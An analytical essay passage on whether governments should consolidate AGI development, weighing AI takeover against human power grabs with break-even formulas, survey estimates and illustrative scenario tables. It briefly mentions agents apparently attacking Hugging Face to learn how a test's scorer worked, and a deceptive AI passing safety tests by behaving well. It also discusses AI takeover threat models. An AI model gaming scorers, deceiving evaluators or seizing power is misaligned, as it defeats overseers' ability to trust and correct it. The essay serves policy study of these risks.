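*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. After reading a description of the alignment problem, 57% of respondents called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI.

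The survey also asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked for the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so differences of a few percentage points in these answers don't mean much.

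Forecasters with a good record on other subjects have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction is narrower than AI takeover because people could survive a takeover, but the question also covered extinction through misuse.

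Both surveys took place long before the incidents of 2026. More recent estimates come from small groups that specialise in AI risk, and they differ even more. At the low end, Forethought puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%. At the high end, estimates from the AI Futures Project, which assume a race, imply a 45% to 90% chance of AI takeover.

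## Weighing the two dangers when the difficulty is unknown

Estimates of the chance of AI takeover vary so widely that a government can't use them to determine how hard alignment is before deciding whether to consolidate AGI development. But it can work out how much consolidation would have to reduce the chance of takeover to justify a greater danger of a power grab, and then judge whether a reduction that large is likely.

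### The break-even rule

Let A be the chance that developers align the AI, and c the chance that somebody then uses it to seize power. Let v be the value of the world after a power grab, on a scale where 0 is as bad as AI takeover and 1 is as good as a world with neither a takeover nor a power grab.

With probability A(1 − c), developers align the AI and nobody seizes power, which is worth 1. With probability Ac, somebody does seize power, which is worth v. With probability 1 − A, the AI is misaligned, which is worth 0. The expected value is therefore

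A(1 − c) + Acv = A[1 − c(1 − v)]

Write a subscript 1 for one project and 0 for several. A government that wants the highest expected value should consolidate if

A₁[1 − c₁(1 − v)] > A₀[1 − c₀(1 − v)]

A coup that relies on misaligned AI counts as AI takeover here, because every misaligned outcome is worth 0.

Suppose a power grab would be exactly as bad as AI takeover, so v is 0. Suppose also that c₀ is 5% and c₁ is 30%, because the leaders of a single project have more opportunity to seize power and fewer rivals to stop them. Both percentages are invented. The condition becomes

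A₁/A₀ > 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.36

so consolidation has to make successful alignment about 36% more likely in relative terms. Going from 20% to 28% would be enough, but going from 60% to 75% would not. And if competing companies already have more than a 74% chance of aligning AGI, a single project can't meet the condition even if it is certain to succeed.

### Three levels of difficulty

The earlier calculations assumed that competing companies would have 3 months for safety work and a single project would have 7, and estimated each one's chance of solving alignment if it takes a median of 1, 6 or 60 months. Multiplying those chances by the chance of avoiding a power grab, 0.95 with several projects and 0.70 with one, gives the chance of a good outcome, meaning neither AI takeover nor a power grab.

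| Case | Several projects | One project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1 month) | 82% | 68% | Several, by 14 points |
| Middle (6 months) | 23% | 39% | One, by 16 points |
| Very hard (60 months) | 0.1% | 1.1% | One, by 1 point |

Someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is can weight each case by its probability. With weights of 50% on the easy case, 30% on the middle and 20% on the very hard, the chance of a good outcome is 48% with several projects and 46% with one. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the chance is 42% with several projects and 43% with one.

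So a person who moves 10 percentage points of probability from the easy case to the middle one will switch to the other option. If the very hard case stays at 20%, the two options are equal when the easy case is at about 44%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points.

The averages are close because consolidating loses 14 points in the easy case and gains 16 in the middle case.

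### What would change the answer

The 7-month lead was estimated assuming that foreign rivals don't react. If the nearest one speeds up enough to cut the project's usable lead to 4 months, the project's chance of a good outcome in the middle case drops from 39% to 24%, and its advantage over several companies shrinks from 16 points to about 1. In the easy case, it is then 18 points behind them. Averaged over the three cases, several companies do better by 9 points with the 50/30/20 weights and by 7 with the 40/40/20 weights. With the very hard case still weighted at 20%, a single project does better only if the easy case gets less than about 4%.

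The result depends as much on c₁, the assumed 30% chance that a single project ends in a power grab, as on the lead. With the 50/30/20 weights and the full 7 months, the two options are equal when c₁ is 27%. The earlier example of a power grab used only 10% for a consolidated project. With that figure, one project is ahead by 59% to 48% overall, and by 88% to 82% even in the easy case. The break-even c₁ is about 16% in the easy case, 59% in the middle case and 92% in the very hard case. Easy alignment therefore counts against consolidation only for someone who thinks a single project has a substantial chance of ending in a power grab.

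The table also assumes that D, the months of work alignment needs, is fairly predictable once we know which case we are in. If the logarithm of D has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the single project's advantage in the middle case falls to less than 3 points, and having several projects is the better option under both sets of weights.

The rule leaves out a danger that pushes the other way. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is optimistic about technical alignment but describes the danger of many people having obedient AGI that can improve itself. One of them could tell an AGI to hide, build up its abilities and strike first. The essay argues that whoever attacks first would probably win, so even peaceful owners would have reason to fear waiting. It suggests that the world could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of such systems under a few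 governments.

With the 50/30/20 weights, a chance of only 4% of such a catastrophe would erase the advantage of several projects. But a single American project would not eliminate foreign AGI, so the comparison should include only the part of the danger that comes from having several domestic developers. A government could reduce that part by controlling access to dangerous capabilities.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

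In Forethought's note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing Western AGI development is probably net bad. Their conclusion fits the rule well if one accepts their view of alignment. They put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, and if that estimate applies to a world with several projects, A₀ is above 90%. Even a single project certain to align its AI would then be worse than several unless its chance of a power grab was below about 15%.

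They also expect centralizing to do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover, partly because China would respond. If A₁ equals A₀ and a power grab does any harm, the rule reduces to c₁ < c₀, so any increase in the danger of a power grab is enough to reject consolidation.

They acknowledge that the danger of AI takeover or of world-ending technologies spreading might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They doubt it, but they "haven't modeled it out".

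A higher estimate of misalignment risk could reverse the verdict, but only if the single project also had a long enough lead. Suppose alignment needs a median of 3 months, so competing companies have a 50% chance of success. A single project would need a 68% chance to justify its extra danger. It would have an 80% chance with a 7-month lead, but only 61% with a 4-month lead. Someone much more pessimistic about alignment could therefore still agree with Hadshar and Davidson if the two were right about China.

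They name several other ways they could be wrong. China might lack the chips to keep up, which would raise A₁. Regulation might be very unlikely to restrain competing companies, which would make A₀ lower than they expect. Someone might design checks that do restrain a single project's leaders, which would lower c₁. Or only a central project might be able to stop thieves. Their firmest advice is that anyone who is very confident that centralizing would be good "shouldn't be."

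These possibilities aren't independent of each other. Hadshar and Davidson point out that good versions of one project and of several probably go together, because both need a government that does its job well. Suppose a competent government could use the law to give competing companies 5 months for safety work instead of 3, or could run a single project with only a 10% chance of a power grab. An incompetent one would leave the companies with 3 months, or run a project with a 50% chance. With the 50/30/20 weights, the chances of a good outcome are:

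| Government | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 57% | 59% |
| Incompetent | 48% | 33% |

Consolidation gains 2 percentage points under the competent government and loses 15 under the incompetent one. If the two governments are equally likely, having several projects averages 53% and having a single project averages 46%. People who imagine a well-run national project should compare it with well-regulated companies, since the same officials would be responsible for both.

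### Whether a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover

So far v has been 0. Many people would set it higher because they think that even a dictator is human and would probably keep other people alive. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans the other way, which would make v negative.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from bad behaviour that others don't notice. Developers choose what to reward in an AI, and they can monitor its actions much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He found the AI systems of early 2025 kinder and more honest than most people, and he expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

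But neither the AI nor the person in this comparison is typical, because each has seized power. If an AI takes over, its developers' methods have failed, so its values are probably worse than expected. Davidson thinks the failure might be limited, though. Training an AI to accept human control is a different task from giving it good values, and developers could fail at the first while partly succeeding at the second. The AI would then seize power but use it for purposes that people could recognise as good.

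Davidson also expects people who seize power to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some might be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals would not have those motives for making people suffer. But people are often cruel to gain power or wealth, so a ruler who already had plenty of both might become less cruel. People are also more predictable than AIs. Most like friendship, love and games, whereas an AI might fill the future with something of no value to anybody.

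Competence matters too. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely intelligent, so it would be less likely than a human ruler to make a disastrous mistake with its new power. Davidson considers this very important, but a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid the same mistakes.

The argument is vulnerable because it extrapolates from chatbots that developers trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. As Davidson acknowledges, future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward results. An AI that mainly wanted to finish tasks efficiently might waste much of the future. The attack on Hugging Face by agents apparently trying to understand how a test's scorer worked is a small example of the behavior such training might encourage.

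Readers of an earlier version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, drew different conclusions. One thought its arguments showed that human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. Another objected that networks trained by reinforcement learning routinely end up with goals completely different from what their trainers wanted, so good training data wouldn't guarantee good values. A third pointed out that extinction caused by AI could be preferable to rule by a person willing to cause severe suffering.

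With the 50/30/20 weights, the two options are equal when v is about 0.1. If v is 0.5, one project scores 0.56 and several projects score 0.49. If v is −0.5, one project scores 0.36 and several score 0.47. The middle case is much less sensitive to v, and one project remains better unless v is below about −1, which would mean that a power grab destroyed twice as much value as AI takeover.

The value of v may also depend on how hard alignment is. One reader argued that harder alignment makes AI takeover both more likely and worse, because the AI's values would be further from human ones. Martin makes a related distinction on his own ten-level scale. Roughly, misaligned AI at levels 1 to 4 has learned a distorted version of what its overseers wanted, so it might care somewhat about human welfare. From level 5 upward, its goals could have nothing to do with what anyone intended.

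If so, a power grab looks worse relative to AI takeover when alignment is easy than when it is hard. Setting v to −0.5 in the easy case increases the lead for several projects from 14 points to 26. But a milder AI takeover also means there is less to lose in the easy case, so those 26 points aren't directly comparable with the 16 in the middle case.

### Learning the difficulty before choosing

The wrong choice is harmful in both the easy and the middle case, so a government would gain by finding out which one it faces. If it knew, it could keep several projects in the easy case and consolidate in the other two. With the 50/30/20 weights, its chance of a good outcome would then be 53%, compared with 48% if it had to choose without knowing. This gain of about 5 points is more than twice the gap between the two options.

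Real evidence would be worth less because it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose the government runs tests to find out whether alignment is easy, and they are right 80% of the time whether it is easy or hard. The benefit falls to less than 3 points. It could fall further if the tests are wrong mainly when alignment is hard, as they would be if a deceptive AI passed them by behaving well.

Waiting can also shorten the eventual project's lead, because researchers need months to run tests and a government needs more months to merge the companies. If the 7-month lead shrinks by 1 month, the benefit of perfect information falls from 5 points to about 4. If it shrinks by 3 months, almost no benefit is left.

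Systems close to AGI would show much more about the difficulty of aligning AGI than today's systems do, but by the time they exist, a merger might take too long to help. The government could wait longer for this evidence if it prepared for a merger in advance by drafting the law, working out how to combine the companies' security systems and deciding who would oversee the project.

The opposite approach is to consolidate first and break the project up if alignment turns out to be easy. This avoids the delay, but it depends on the government being able to undo the merger. If the government could always do so before anyone seized power, consolidating first would also give a 53% chance of a good outcome. If it never could, the chance would be 46%. If waiting would shorten the project's lead by 3 months, consolidating first is better when the government has more than about a 31% chance of undoing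 the merger in time.

The chance is probably lower than that. The people who would have to agree to a break-up would lose power by it, and they would have the only AGI. The old companies would have lost their staff and customers, and perhaps the knowledge of how to train models without the project. Even a government that wanted competition back might need years to rebuild it, and foreign rivals would have kept working in the meantime.

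*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) also considers competition between developers under common rules the easiest arrangement to leave. A government can tighten the rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium, or it can nationalise the companies. A national race is much harder to leave, because it damages the trust that international cooperation would need. The paper therefore suggests that uncertainty is a reason to prefer the more flexible strategy when circumstances allow.

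A government might try to make consolidation reversible from the start, for instance with a law that dissolved the project after two years unless legislators renewed it. That would restrain leaders who respected the law. But Hadshar, quoted in Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to a podcast, doubts that today's checks and balances, which developed over centuries at human speed, will carry over to AI. A vast AI workforce might let its owners get around them completely. Such a workforce might also do more in two years than a legislature could keep up with.

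Keeping several projects isn't always reversible either. If one company pulls far ahead while the government waits, the government may no longer be strong enough to force a merger. If a company releases its model's weights or thieves copy them, nobody can recall them.

### Who gains from calling alignment hard

A government would depend on experts to interpret its evidence, and many of those experts would have a stake in the answer. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that if the technical argument for aligning AGI to its owners' instructions is even weakly right, it will be "an excuse for the people in charge" to do what they already wanted to do.

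Somebody who hopes to control the only AGI project could use claims about difficulty as an excuse for consolidation. The most useful claim for them is that alignment is too hard for companies in a race but feasible for one well-funded project. Saying that alignment is impossible would gain them little, because that is an argument for stopping. Saying that it is easy wouldn't help much either, since companies could then manage by themselves.

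That claim might be true, and it describes the middle case, where consolidation does the most good. But it is poor evidence when it comes from someone who would make it whether or not it was true. Suppose a would-be project leader would call alignment hard 95% of the time if it is hard and 90% of the time if it is easy. A listener who thought the two equally likely should then raise their probability that alignment is hard from 50% to about 51%.

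People who want to race have the opposite incentive. Martin has written that most people who see a growing threat from authoritarian states want to race and think alignment will not be too difficult. This group includes the leaders of many AI companies, who may have "less patriotic reasons" for saying so. He also thinks many opponents of racing play down the authoritarian threat. He regards the correlation between these views as a mistake, because the danger of hurried AGI development and the hostility of China are separate questions.

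This suggests giving more weight to people whose beliefs weaken the case for the policy they favour. An official who wants a national project but thinks alignment is easy is more credible on alignment than one whose every belief supports the project. The same applies to a company that opposes nationalisation but reports that its safety methods are failing. A government could also decide what evidence would justify consolidation before it sees any test results, and have the tests run by people who wouldn't gain or lose a job through consolidation.

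### Whether uncertainty favours a moratorium

A government that doesn't know how hard alignment is could also choose a moratorium, an option readers debated under the post by Martin, Bullock and Katzke. The post's heat map favours a moratorium mostly when alignment is very hard. One reader replied that even a modest chance of hard alignment should be enough to justify one, because misalignment would do so much more harm than delay. On this view, letting developers continue under common rules makes sense only if alignment is almost certainly easy. A national race makes sense only if the country is also confident that it will win and would use its victory better than its rival. The reader allowed an exception if a moratorium had a reasonable chance of preventing friendly AI forever.

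Martin agreed with part of this. The heat map shows the best strategy for someone who already knows the difficulty and the timeline, and he thought a model with full probability distributions would probably favour a moratorium more, especially if it put a lot of weight on short timelines or hard alignment.

But he argued that a moratorium could have worse results than delay. A country might attempt one, lose its lead, and then face misaligned AI from another developer without the defences it could have built. He considered a half-successful moratorium the worst outcome if alignment is feasible. A moratorium is also the least likely of the three strategies to be adopted, so its supporters might use up their influence and get nothing.

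The three-case calculation can show how much this objection matters. Suppose a lasting halt gives researchers ten useful years, and its enforcers have the same 30% chance of seizing power as the leaders of a single project. With the 50/30/20 weights, the chance of a good outcome is 67%. If a failed halt leaves the leading company only one month ahead, that chance falls to 25%. Keeping several projects gives a 48% chance, so attempting a halt is better only if it has more than about a 56% chance of lasting.

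If a failed attempt did no damage and left the leading company with its usual 3 months, a halt would be worth attempting however small its chance of success. So the reader and Martin disagree more about how much harm a failed moratorium would do than about how bad misalignment would be. A proposal that let the leading developers keep their advantage until their rivals had verifiably stopped would avoid much of that harm.

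Other readers argued about whether a halt could last. One thought it would take a totalitarian world government that policed personal computers, since limits on large training runs would cause only a minor delay. Another compared chips with pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be turned into methamphetamine, and saw no difference in kind between controlling the two. The first replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and that mostly effective controls wouldn't be enough when AI can help make a biological weapon. Part of this dispute is about how many chips a dangerous system needs. A few uncontrolled chips matter little if superintelligence will need a huge datacentre for many years, but they could matter a lot if the danger is a weaker model helping a terrorist.

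*AI pause will likely backfire* argues against a global pause, even one governments could enforce, on the grounds that the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. In the calculation, this means a higher c for the enforcers. If their chance of seizing power were above about 50%, even a halt certain to last ten years would be worse than letting several projects compete.

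These thresholds are so demanding because half of the weight is on the easy case, where competing companies would probably succeed and a failed halt could ruin their chances. For someone sure of being in the very hard case, a halt would be worth attempting even if it had only a 3% chance of lasting, because a lasting halt offers a 53% chance of a good outcome there and a single project offers 1.1%.
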